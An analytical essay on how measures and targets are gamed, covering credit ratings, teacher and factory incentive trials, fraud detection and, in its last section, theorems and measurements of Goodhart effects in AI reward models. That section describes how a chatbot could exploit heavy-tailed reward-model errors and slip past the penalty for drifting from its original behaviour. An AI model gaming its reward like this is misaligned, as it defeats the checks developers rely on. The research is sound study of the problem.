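In a 2012 paper, John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged tranches of other securities. They found that a leading rating agency often rated more of a CDO as AAA than its own main model supported, and that it made the largest adjustments to CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA share. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the analysts were probably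 not adjusting for useful information that the model lacked.

Ratings of ordinary mortgage securities were more reliable. Like state test scores, they were inflated but still informative. Adam Ashcraft and colleagues found that riskier pools received fewer AAA ratings, but that rating standards declined between early 2005 and mid-2007, at the peak of the boom.

Besides being gamed, the models relied on data from years when house prices were rising, and they underestimated how many loans could default together. For example, a pool might contain 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and have a top tranche that loses money only if more than 20 default. The chance of that loss is practically zero if the bonds default independently, but 5% if they all depend on national house prices and default together. Selecting the structures that looked safest in the model meant selecting those most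 sensitive to this error.

The size of the resulting losses depends on which securities we count. According to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. But a downgraded security doesn't necessarily lose money, and Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. CDOs made from mortgage securities did far worse. Larry Cordell and colleagues calculated that investors had to write off about $420 billion of the $641 billion issued.

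The crisis cost the United States between $6 trillion and $14 trillion in lost output, according to a 2013 estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The CDO losses equal 3 to 7% of that, but this fraction does not measure how much of the crisis the ratings caused. Losses on securities that investors had thought safe set off a panic, and the ratings were part of the reason banks had little capital to absorb the losses. But the panic also depended on a housing bubble, banks that relied on very short-term loans, and lenders with almost no capital to spare. Spain and Ireland had disastrous property crashes without a large market in American-style subprime securities. Inflated ratings probably made the American crisis considerably worse, but nobody has a credible estimate of how much.

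Where the rules treated AAA securities as safe, though, they seem to have had the opposite of their intended effect. Regulators wanted banks to hold safer assets, but the rules rewarded banks for holding securities whose risks were hidden and whose losses tended to come all at once. Mass downgrades began in July 2007, about two and a half years after standards started to slip. S&P agreed to pay $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their ratings. Congress told regulators in 2010 to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

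### Leaderboards for using AI

A much smaller failure in 2026 shows how quickly employees can game a new metric. Several technology companies wanted their staff to work more productively with AI, so they began counting the tokens each person used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. AI companies charge by the token, so the count measures cost more directly than it measures useful work.

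Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *Tokenmaxxing spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes people creating AI agents to do unnecessary work.

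Officially, the numbers did not count towards performance reviews, but one employee told the *Financial Times* that managers looked at them anyway. These reports do not cover how much computing the staff wasted or whether the campaign also led some of them to use AI well, so they show only that staff inflated the numbers.

Meta's staff had a similar leaderboard, which an employee took down two days after the press reported on it, according to Fortune (2026). This was by far the shortest delay between exposure and correction in any of these cases, probably because the leaderboard was informal and nobody's profits depended on it. The notice on the page gave the leak of its data as the reason and did not mention wasted tokens. Meta kept a separate official dashboard of its software engineers' token use, and had already told all its employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation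 of their work in 2026.

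## Randomised and laboratory experiments on incentives

The Wells Fargo and Volkswagen cases are famous because they went badly wrong, but researchers choose the setting of an experiment before they know how it will turn out. They assign the incentive at random, so the group that doesn't receive it shows what would have happened without it. They can also plan an audit measure in advance.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

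Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 struggling primary schools in western Kenya, where teachers were absent about 20% of the time. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered teachers at 50 of the schools, chosen by lottery, prizes if their pupils did well on the district exams. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary. Nearly half of the 50 schools won a prize.

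The charity tried to block one obvious trick, keeping weak pupils away from the exam. It counted any pupil who was enrolled at the start but missed the exam as scoring 15 out of 100 on the multiple-choice papers, where guessing would earn about 25, and zero on the English essay.

By the second year, the score that decided the prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the others. About two-thirds of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Averaged over the seven papers, a pupil who stayed away was counted as scoring about 13 points, while those who sat the exam averaged 38, a difference of 25. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 0.07 × 25 = 1.8 points to a school's average. Pupils who sat the exam also scored 1.7 points more, but only 59% of pupils sat it, so this added 1 point to the average.

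The charity also set its own tests, which did not count towards the prizes. In the second year these covered English and mathematics, and pupils had to write in most of the answers. The prize schools did no better on them than the other schools (the estimated difference was −0.02 standard deviations). Their teachers were no more likely to be at school or to set homework, and their pupils were just as likely to drop out. But their headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on other questions. A year after the prizes ended, the prize schools no longer scored higher on the formula used to award them.

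This was mostly inflation. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that the prizes reduced learning, and poorer children may have benefited from exam practice that richer ones already had. The estimates are also imprecise. The true effect on the charity's tests could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to +0.11, and the difference between the results on the two kinds of exam could be due to chance.

### Bonuses for teachers in India

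A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a much better result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) compared 300 rural primary schools over the two school years from 2005 to 2007. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. In another 100, all the teachers could earn a shared bonus for the school's progress, and the remaining 100 had no bonus.

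In the first year, teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point above five that average scores in mathematics and language rose. A rise of 12 points paid 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. The average bonus was about 3% of annual pay.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.17 ahead in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although teachers earned no bonus for those subjects. The gains in mathematics and language seem to explain this, as better reading probably helps with most subjects. When Muralidharan and Sundararaman controlled for those gains, the bonus schools had little or no remaining advantage in science and social studies.

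Coaching does not seem to explain the results either. Pupils improved about as much on new questions as on ones from earlier tests, and about as much on questions in an unfamiliar format as on standard textbook exercises. Teachers were still absent about a quarter of the time, but more of them said they had given practice tests (30%, against 14% in the schools without bonuses) or taught extra classes outside school hours (16% against 5%).

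Muralidharan and Sundararaman designed the scheme to resist gaming. The bonus depended on every pupil's progress, so teachers had little reason to focus on those near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test lowered the average. Outside teams ran the tests and marked them centrally.

### Why the two trials disagree

The form of the bonus may explain part of the difference between the Kenyan and Indian results. The Kenyan prizes went to whole schools, and in India the shared bonus raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for the individual one. Muralidharan and Sundararaman make a version of the argument that Indian teachers were doing so little to begin with that any extra effort was bound to help, but this can't explain the difference, because Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often.

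The format of the exams is probably another reason. Almost all the Kenyan district papers were multiple choice, so teaching pupils never to leave a blank was an easy way to gain marks. In India, multiple-choice questions made up less than half of each test.

The Kenyan and Indian results also conflict less than they appear to, because the Kenyan trial could not rule out a gain of 0.11 on the unrewarded tests, as large as the Indian gain in science.

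Muralidharan and Sundararaman's results cover only years in which teachers could still earn the bonus, so it is harder to say whether the learning would have lasted. Glewwe and colleagues point out that gains from other programmes in the same part of Kenya persisted after those programmes ended. Muralidharan and Sundararaman reply that the effects of almost all education programmes fade, so fading is weak evidence that teachers only coached for the exam. They also cite two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, which found that performance pay had no effect on learning.

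### Speed and quality in Chinese factories

Factories allow a more direct test of the multitask model, because workers can often produce goods faster by lowering their quality. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item in secret.

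Each session lasted about three days, beginning with a normal workday. On one of the next two days, workers could earn a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. On the other, they received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Half the workers, chosen at random, had the bonus day first. The bonus came to roughly 40% of normal pay.

| Day | Output compared with the normal day | Average defect rate |
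|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 0.9% |
| Letter only | +9% | 1.2% |
| Bonus | +26% | 1.6% |

A simple before-and-after study would have credited the bonus with raising output by 26%, when its own contribution was about 16%.

Quality fell, but the loss was small compared with the gain in output. Suppose a worker makes 100 clocks on the letter-only day and 116 on the bonus day, and each clock has at most one fault. The number of faulty clocks rises from 1.2 to 1.9, and the number of good ones from 98.8 to 114.1. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm would lose out only if one extra faulty clock cost it more than about 23 good clocks were worth. That is unlikely for clocks, though quite possible for a product such as brakes. This is a mild case of displacement. The bonus may still have been a bad deal for the firm, because it raised pay by 40% and output by only 16%.

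The effect of the bonus depended heavily on how workers were normally paid. Those on an hourly wage produced 29% more than on the letter-only day, and their defects rose. Those who already earned a piece rate produced only 4% more, with no clear change in defects. The published version, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also finds a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

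The likely explanation is that piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit. They may also have been cutting corners before the experiment began, but the experiment could not show this because the factories did different jobs and their normal defect rates were not comparable. A trial that adds a new incentive to a strong existing one may therefore find little harm, even if the existing incentive caused a lot.

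Secrecy also mattered, since people often seem to protect an unrewarded part of their work if someone can see how well they do it. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Tanjim Hossain and John List paid workers for quantity on tasks where managers could see the quality, and found no loss of quality. Raj Chetty and colleagues found something similar when they paid academic referees to review papers promptly for an economics journal. The referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

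### Surrogation

The factory workers presumably knew when they were being careless, but people can also lose sight of a goal without realising it. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the strategy it stands for.

For example, a hotel might want its guests to feel welcome and track this with a survey. A manager who sees the survey score as a rough guide might pay to make the rooms quieter, even if the survey has no question about noise. A manager who surrogates might reject the idea, sincerely believing that quieter rooms would do nothing for the guests.

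Choi and colleagues base their explanation on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead. For example, people may ask whether something will raise the score instead of whether it will make guests feel welcome.

Two experiments varied how managers' pay depended on measures of a strategy. Surrogation, in which managers treat a measure as if it were the strategy itself, was most common when pay depended on a single measure and less common when it depended on several measures of the same strategy. Perhaps people find it easier to remember that no measure is the goal when they have several, which sometimes conflict.

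In other experiments, managers who chose the strategy themselves were less likely to surrogate (treat a measure as if it were the strategy), but merely deliberating about the strategy did not help. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested whether more flexible measurement systems would reduce surrogation in product innovation, and UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* recommends flexible metrics for this purpose.

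*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions which respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This fits the idea that a measure is easier to think about than the goal behind it, but the finding doesn't show that anyone made a worse decision as a result.

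Surrogation requires no dishonesty, so investigators who look only for cheating would miss it. It could also affect the principal, who is supposed to notice when the measure and the goal diverge. If the hotel's owners also think the score is the same as guests' satisfaction, they have no reason to check. But these experiments measure people's judgements in the laboratory, so we can't use them to estimate how much surrogation harms real organisations.

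### How small stakes and short trials bias the results

None of the field trials found that incentives left things worse than before. This is good evidence that modest, carefully run incentives seldom do, but much weaker evidence about strong incentives that last for years.

The stakes for teachers were small. The Kenyan prizes were worth about 2 to 4% of a year's pay, whereas a Soviet factory director could lose a large part of a month's salary whenever the factory missed its plan. Small stakes probably make failures look milder, because few people will risk their job for a small prize. They may also hide some benefits. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that larger prizes, or prizes for individual teachers, might have encouraged broader teaching, though they might also have led to cheating or to schools pushing out weak pupils.

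Short trials can understate the harm from incentives because they miss damage that builds up slowly, such as the loss of customers who bought faulty clocks. They can also overstate it, because people have little reason to work for long-term results when a scheme is temporary. The Kenyan prizes were explicitly temporary, and the factory workers probably saw the bonus as a one-off chance. With a permanent bonus, teachers might have put more work into lasting learning, and managers would have had time to notice the faulty goods and inspect more of them. Trials also end on a planned date, so they provide almost no evidence about how long an ordinary institution would keep a failing target.

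It is clearer that experiments understate the failures because participants have little time to learn how to game a measure. In Kenya, the gain on the reward formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. Some teachers had not fully realised until the first prize ceremony that absent pupils counted against them. In India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman had no reason to suspect cheating in the first year but found two cases in the second. They expect teachers to become more sophisticated about the bonus formula if the scheme becomes permanent policy.

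The people who design trials also set incentives more carefully than most institutions do. A government that copied the Indian bonus but let schools mark their own tests would probably get worse results. It would be unethical to randomly assign grain quotas or rewards for killing, so there are no experiments on the kinds of target that have done the most harm.

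## How failures were detected and corrected, and which were never seen

Outside trials, which end on a date their designers chose, a failing target continues until someone notices the problem and someone with enough authority, often a different person, acts on it. In the table below, exposure means the first recorded time that evidence reached someone outside the group producing the false or harmful results. Many of the dates are approximate.

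| Case | Start | Exposure | Who exposed it | End | Correction lag in years (before + after exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False output reports in the Soviet Union | By the 1930s | 1930s | Party investigators | 1991 | Over 50 (a few + over 50) |
| Illegal Soviet whaling | 1948 | 1993 | An adviser to President Yeltsin | 1972 | 24 (ended before exposure) |
| Grain targets in China | 1958 | 1959 | The defence minister | 1961 | 3 (1 + 2) |
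| Meat deliveries in Riazan | 1959 | 1959 | State inspectors | 1960 | Under 2 (a few months + 1½) |
| Inflated state test scores in the US | 1994 | 2000 | Independent researchers | Still present in 2024 | 30 so far (6 + 24) |
| Unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo | 2002 | 2010 | Staff whose complaints reached federal examiners | 2016 | 14 (8 + 6) |
| Murders of civilians in Colombia | 2003 | 2007 | A magazine | 2008 | 5½ (4½ + 1) |
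| Poor care at Stafford Hospital | 2005 | 2007 | Patients' relatives | 2009 | 4 (2½ + 1½) |
| Inflated credit ratings | 2005 | 2007 | Nobody in particular; the loans went bad | 2007 | 2½ (2½ + 0) |
| Volkswagen's test software | 2008 | 2014 | University engineers | 2015 | 7 (6 + 1) |
| Falsified waiting times for US veterans | 2011 | 2014 | A retired doctor | 2014 | 3 (3 + under 1) |

The median lag is five and a half years. Six of the eleven failures ended within about a year and a half of exposure, and most of those involved victims the press could describe or a clear breach of the law. Test score inflation involved neither, and it has continued for more than two decades since it was exposed.

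Corrections were slowest where the people in charge wanted to believe the numbers. Fernández-Dols (2024), a psychologist, argues that whether a proxy counts as a success depends less on its accuracy than on a society's willingness to keep up the illusion of reaching its goal. The argument fits the Soviet Union, where admitting that reports were false meant admitting that plans were impossible. It fits Volkswagen less well, since regulators had been satisfied with the test results but changed their minds once they had measurements from the road.

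### Audits and whistle-blowers

An outside audit compares the proxy with a second measure that nobody is rewarded for, as the engineers did when they drove Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads. It fails if nobody has to act on the result, as happened with the national tests in American schools. It also fails if the auditor depends on the people it is checking. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the statisticians who questioned Stafford's death rate had to rely on diagnoses the hospital's own staff recorded. In Colombia, there is some evidence that officers weakened the courts that should have caught them.

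Audits are also easier to game when people know exactly what the auditor will check. David Haig, a biologist, makes this point about education in a commentary on the article by John and colleagues. Students can prepare for a published list of criteria much more easily than for a teacher's overall judgement. They may try harder to do good work when they don't know the criteria, but they then have to trust the person judging it.

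Whistle-blowers can see what an audit misses because they watch the work being done. But most of them work for the people they would accuse. The employee who wrote to Khrushchev about Riazan's missing meat, for example, was denounced as a slanderer. The doctor who exposed the veterans' waiting times had already retired, which probably made it easier to speak out.

Sometimes nobody close to the problem has a reason to complain, because each party benefits from the others' gaming. Milind Watve, an independent researcher in India, calls this "proxy complementarity" in another commentary on John and colleagues' article. His example is academic publishing. Journals gain prestige when their papers are cited, and researchers advance their careers by publishing in prestigious journals. Reviewers may press authors to cite the reviewers' own work, and authors may agree in order to get their papers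 accepted. Universities and funders can then judge researchers by citations and journal prestige without the expense of reading their work. Soviet factories that reported deliveries they had not made similarly relied on their customers' silence.

### Customers

Customers can correct a bad target without knowing it exists. If a restaurant rewards its cooks only for speed and the food gets worse, people eat somewhere else. This works when customers can judge what they pay for and have an alternative.

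Many of the failures in the table did not meet these conditions. Volkswagen's customers liked their cars, and most of the people who breathed the exhaust had not bought one. Soviet factories had to accept poor materials because they had no other supplier. In public services, dissatisfied users may not affect the budget. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) lists this separation of costs from revenues among the features that make misleading performance figures more likely in government.

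Customers' own judgement can also be unreliable. John and colleagues treat sweetness as the body's proxy for nutritional value, which worked well when sweet things were mostly nutritious. A company can now profit from food that tastes sweet but provides little nutrition. Repeat purchases show that people want a product, but they are weaker evidence that it is good for them.

### Competition between organisations

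If customers leave, organisations with the worst measures should lose out to their rivals. This idea is central to John and colleagues' theory, which they apply to brains and animals as well as institutions.

They argue that a pressure towards failure arises whenever two conditions hold. First, something must reward or select people according to the proxy. Second, the system must be complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. For example, a sales manager might reward staff for the number of calls they make. Making more calls to likely buyers raises both calls and sales. Hanging up quickly raises only the number of calls, while patiently answering a buyer's questions raises sales but leaves less time for other calls. The manager hopes to encourage more calls to likely buyers, but the reward also draws effort towards hanging up quickly and away from answering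 questions.

John and colleagues suggest that this pressure is stronger in more complex systems, because these offer more ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal, but they admit that nobody has tested this rigorously. They also stress that pressure makes the proxy diverge from the goal only if nothing constrains it.

Market selection among companies can limit failures of metrics. Suppose a company wants profit but judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. If the staff make thousands of useless calls, revenue falls and the department's managers have a reason to change the measure. If the department hides the problem by faking its revenue, the company's profits fall and its directors have a reason to investigate. If they don't, the company may eventually go bankrupt. John and colleagues call market selection a "hard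 constraint" on failures within a business, and they expect failures to last longer and go further in institutions that don't face it.

The table only weakly supports this theory. The three company failures lasted between two and a half and fourteen years, whereas the longest failures were all in governments or state schools. But several government failures ended sooner than the one at Wells Fargo. The market also ended only one of the company failures, the inflated credit ratings. Regulators and journalists were mostly responsible for ending the other two.

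One reason is that competition penalises only the failures that reduce profit. Volkswagen's false test results helped it sell cars. Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, points out in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that profit is itself a proxy for people's welfare and can fail in the same way. The standard example is pollution, which often harms people who have no part in the sale. A carbon tax is meant to correct this proxy by making the polluter's profit reflect some of the harm.

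Competition can also leave room for a lot of waste, as it did at the software company whose salespeople timed deals to raise their own pay. It can even keep an inflated measure in place, because an organisation that corrects its measure when its competitors do not can suffer for it. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy.

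One commentator on the article objected, more basically, that selection can remove a company with a bad measure or favour one that already has a good measure, but it cannot invent or repair a measure. Someone has to do that deliberately. Selection also cannot favour a measure before it brings any benefit, whereas a person can plan ahead.

John and colleagues reply that the limit itself is hard to dispute, since a company that pursues its internal indicators and stays unprofitable for too long will go bankrupt. They agree that much can develop within it for reasons other than selection. They add that people write most of a market's rules and so partly choose what it selects for.

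This reply successfully defends the limit but does not explain where better measures come from. Part of an answer may be that, as Braganza says in the Bonn interview, managers know their jobs are at risk if they let their indicators go wrong. Competition gives them a motive to look for a better measure, but they still need to know what is going wrong and think of a replacement. Selection therefore seems a plausible limit on how much a company's measures can harm the company, but a much less reliable way of making them good.

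### Replacing a worn-out measure

Even a good measure may need replacing eventually. In 1994 the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described a "performance paradox", in which the indicators an organisation uses have only a weak relationship to how well it performs. They argued that this happens because indicators wear out. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, lists four causes. In the town with the June arithmetic test, they might look like this:

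| Cause | What happens in the town |
|---|---|
| Positive learning | All the schools teach arithmetic so well that nearly every pupil gets full marks |
| Perverse learning | Teachers find out what the test covers and drill pupils on that |
| Selection | The town closes or replaces its weakest schools, so the rest all score about the same |
| Suppression | Officials ignore the differences that remain |

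In each case the test no longer helps the town tell a good school from a bad one. In the first case this is because the schools improved, and in the third because the worst ones are gone. So when a measure stops being informative, as Strathern predicted, the target may have succeeded. The town would need an audit measure to find out whether it had.

After reading the commentaries, John and colleagues distinguished "open" failures, in which a proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to the pressure on it, from "closed" ones, in which the pressure made it worse. The two can call for opposite responses. Extending the June test may help if it covers too few schools, but raising the stakes will probably make things worse if teachers are already drilling for it.

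A replacement measure also gives people something new to game. John and colleagues call the resulting contest a "proxy treadmill", and their clearest example is pregnancy. Mothers' bodies once used one of their own hormones as a sign that an early embryo was healthy. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it. Mothers' bodies came to require more of the mimic, and embryos evolved to produce very large amounts of it in a form that lasts longer in the blood. Similarly, when school grades rise until most applicants have good ones, universities ask for extracurricular activities, and applicants start collecting those.

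This process can make institutions steadily more complicated. Braganza cites the historian Jerry Muller's warning that adding ever more indicators makes the administrative staff grow, and that their paperwork takes time from the real work. In a hospital, that would mean less time for patients.

To slow the treadmill, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommend in another commentary using several measures and changing them over time. Ideally, each measure would last long enough for people to improve their work but not long enough for them to learn how to game it. John and colleagues think this can help, but warn that any consistent formula for combining measures produces a single score, which people can game too. Van Thiel and Leeuw also recommend multiple indicators, along with moderate pressure to meet them. Moderating the pressure may matter more, since changing the indicators did little for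 Soviet planners while the bonuses stayed large.

### How much corporate fraud nobody catches

All these remedies require someone to notice that something is wrong. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how often misconduct at large American public companies goes unnoticed. Much of that misconduct is misleading financial reporting, so the estimate is a reasonable guide to how well institutions detect false measures.

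The difficulty is that researchers can count only the frauds that someone caught. The true rate of fraud is

rate of fraud = rate of caught fraud / share of frauds caught,

and the share caught is normally unknown. Dyck and colleagues estimated it from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large public companies. One of its clients was the energy company Enron, whose huge accounting fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss another Enron. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also began searching these companies for the next scandal.

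Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that began before this extra scrutiny, so fear of it could not have prevented them. Suppose such frauds come to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the true rate is 3% and ordinary scrutiny catches only a third of frauds.

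Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that ordinary scrutiny catches about a third of frauds, with a plausible range of 24 to 45%. This implies that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7 to 14%. The share caught depends on the type of misconduct, from 29% for frauds that auditors detect to 52% for those that lead to a formal release from the financial regulator. An earlier draft of the paper (2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds come to light and that one company in seven was committing fraud. It is therefore safer to conclude that most fraud goes undetected than to rely on any exact figure.

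The two assumptions could bias the result in opposite directions. The searchers probably missed some frauds, so even more would remain hidden than Dyck and colleagues estimate. But if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, the method would exaggerate hidden fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Other researchers found more manipulation of earnings among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, where Enron was based, but Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared similar companies in Texas.

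"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. Companies almost always settle such cases before a verdict, so nobody proves that the deception was intentional. The broadest measure also includes companies that hid some other offence from their shareholders, such as an auction house that did not disclose its price-fixing.

To estimate the cost, Dyck and colleagues used earlier findings that a company loses about 25% of its share value when someone exposes a fraud, and about 11% when the fraud stays hidden. With a third of frauds caught, the average loss is

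0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 11% ≈ 16%.

If 10% of companies are committing fraud, the annual cost is about 1.6% of the value of all public companies, or $830 billion in 2021. Hidden frauds account for nearly half of this cost, although each does less damage than a detected one. The estimate does not measure the harm to society, because it counts losses to shareholders, and part of those losses occurs because exposure damages a company's reputation.

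Few institutions receive as much scrutiny as these companies. Professional auditors and a dedicated regulator check them, and specialist lawyers look for grounds to sue after every large fall in a share price. Detection is probably worse in most schools, hospitals and government offices, though nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for them. In Chicago, classroom cheating seems to have very rarely led to disciplinary action.

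### Which failures become famous

Serious failures are more likely than mild ones to come to light, so the known cases are a biased sample. Suppose a country has 100 targets. Forty work well, 50 lead to mildly inflated figures and 10 do serious harm. Journalists report 6 of the serious failures and 2 of the mild ones. Someone who reads the newspapers would conclude that three-quarters of failures are serious, when the true share is one in six. The reader would also miss 52 of the 60 failures, including 4 serious ones, and hear nothing about the 40 targets that worked.

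A list of scandals can exaggerate how bad a typical failure is and understate the total harm. Studies that cover a whole population, instead of starting from a scandal, tend to find milder problems. The average gap between state and national test results since 2009 is much smaller than the well-known gaps in Texas and Kentucky. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of large companies misstate their accounts in an average year, even excluding clerical errors, which is about four times the share that commit securities fraud.

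Successful targets get little attention. Without the economists' study of England's four-hour target, people would probably know the target mainly for the failures at Stafford.

Failures are especially likely to stay hidden when nobody measures what is being neglected. A falsified record can contradict other records, but if a school neglects curiosity and nobody measures it, there are no records to compare. Watve argues that this is a serious problem in science, where the goal is hard to define and people come to treat publications and funding as progress. His example is type 2 diabetes, which he thinks researchers have made no real progress in preventing or curing, despite publishing an enormous amount about it. That judgement is contentious, and it is hard to settle without an agreed measure of progress. Competition can also hide failures, because when a bad measure bankrupts a company,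 there may be nobody left with a reason to investigate what went wrong.

Anecdotes also distort the record, since people repeat the most entertaining ones whether or not anyone has checked them. The "cobra effect" takes its name from a story about a cobra bounty in colonial India, but the evidence for the story is thin. John and colleagues list it in a table and cite only a 2001 book by the economist Horst Siebert, written long after British rule ended. The story could be true, but a modern retelling is not enough to establish that officials offered the bounty, that people bred snakes to claim it, or that there were more cobras afterwards.

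The Hanoi rat bounty has much better support. John and colleagues rely on a 2003 study by the historian Michael Vann. In the spring of 1902, French officials who feared plague began paying rat catchers for each dead rat. The piles of bodies became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying for tails and offered the general public one cent for each. Residents brought in thousands. People then began to see live rats without tails, which the catchers may have released to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

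This is good evidence of gaming, but the claim that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats is less certain. John and colleagues say the rat population surged when the programme ended and breeders released their stock, but they also say that officials needed a proxy because a continuous census of the city's rats was not feasible.

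## What happens as optimisation grows stronger: theorems and measurements in AI systems

People can usually try only a few ways of raising a measure. A teacher can experiment on one state test a year, and a factory director can adjust a few reports a month. A computer can write 60,000 answers to one question and keep the one that scores highest. Evidence from human institutions therefore covers only a limited range of optimisation pressure. Mathematicians have worked out what happens under stronger pressure, given various assumptions, and AI researchers have measured some of these effects.

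### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

The simplest model treats the proxy as the goal plus an error, and optimisation as choosing candidates with ever higher proxy values. If the error is normally distributed, independent of the goal and has the same variance as the goal, this is the regressional failure behind the town's school prize, and the expected goal keeps rising, but half as fast as the proxy.

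The result is very different if the error has a heavier tail than the goal. A heavy-tailed error is usually small but occasionally enormous. Honest marking mistakes on an exam are probably close to normally distributed, while altered answer sheets are more like a heavy-tailed error, since they add nothing to scores at most schools and a great deal at a few.

In the table below, the goal and both errors have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The goal is normally distributed, and the heavy-tailed error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)².

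| Proxy value | Expected goal with normal error | Expected goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of 3, the proxy with the heavy-tailed error is at least as good a guide as the other proxy. Beyond that, the gain falls towards zero, because a huge score almost always comes from a huge error. About one candidate in 4,500 scores above 10, so picking the top scorer from several thousand loses most of the gain. Someone who had only chosen among twenty candidates would have little warning of this.

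*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, stronger selection raises the goal's expected value without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, that value returns to its starting average. This second outcome, which the paper calls catastrophic, means only that optimising achieved no more than not optimising. In the terms used for human targets, it is an extreme case of inflation.

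El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when someone should stop selecting. They distinguish a weak effect, in which a higher proxy no longer helps the goal, from a strong one, in which the two become negatively correlated among the top candidates. When the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the expected goal rises at first and then falls sharply. Their rough rule for such cases is to keep at least a share

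√(1/ρ² − 1)

of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all of them. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about the top half. With 0.99 it means keeping the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995.

These thresholds depend on the error having a heavy tail. If they applied everywhere, they would rule out most hiring and university admissions. With normal errors, the correlation among top candidates weakens so slowly that the loss hardly matters. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes more reliable at the top. This might be true when investors choose start-ups, if a few start-ups are worth vastly more than the rest.

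Kwa and his co-authors looked for heavy tails in two reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for text that the model greatly overrated found nothing worth exploiting. This is reassuring about those two models, which were small even by 2024 standards, but the proofs that optimisation helps also assume that error and goal are independent, and Kwa and his colleagues think this assumption fails in practice.

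They also found a weakness in the common safeguard of penalising a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the error is heavy-tailed, a chatbot could answer normally almost every time but very rarely give an answer with an extremely high score. Its average score could then rise without limit while the penalty stayed close to zero.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Suppose that bad candidates tend to have larger positive errors than good ones. If both quantities are normal, the expected goal changes with each point of the proxy by

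(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

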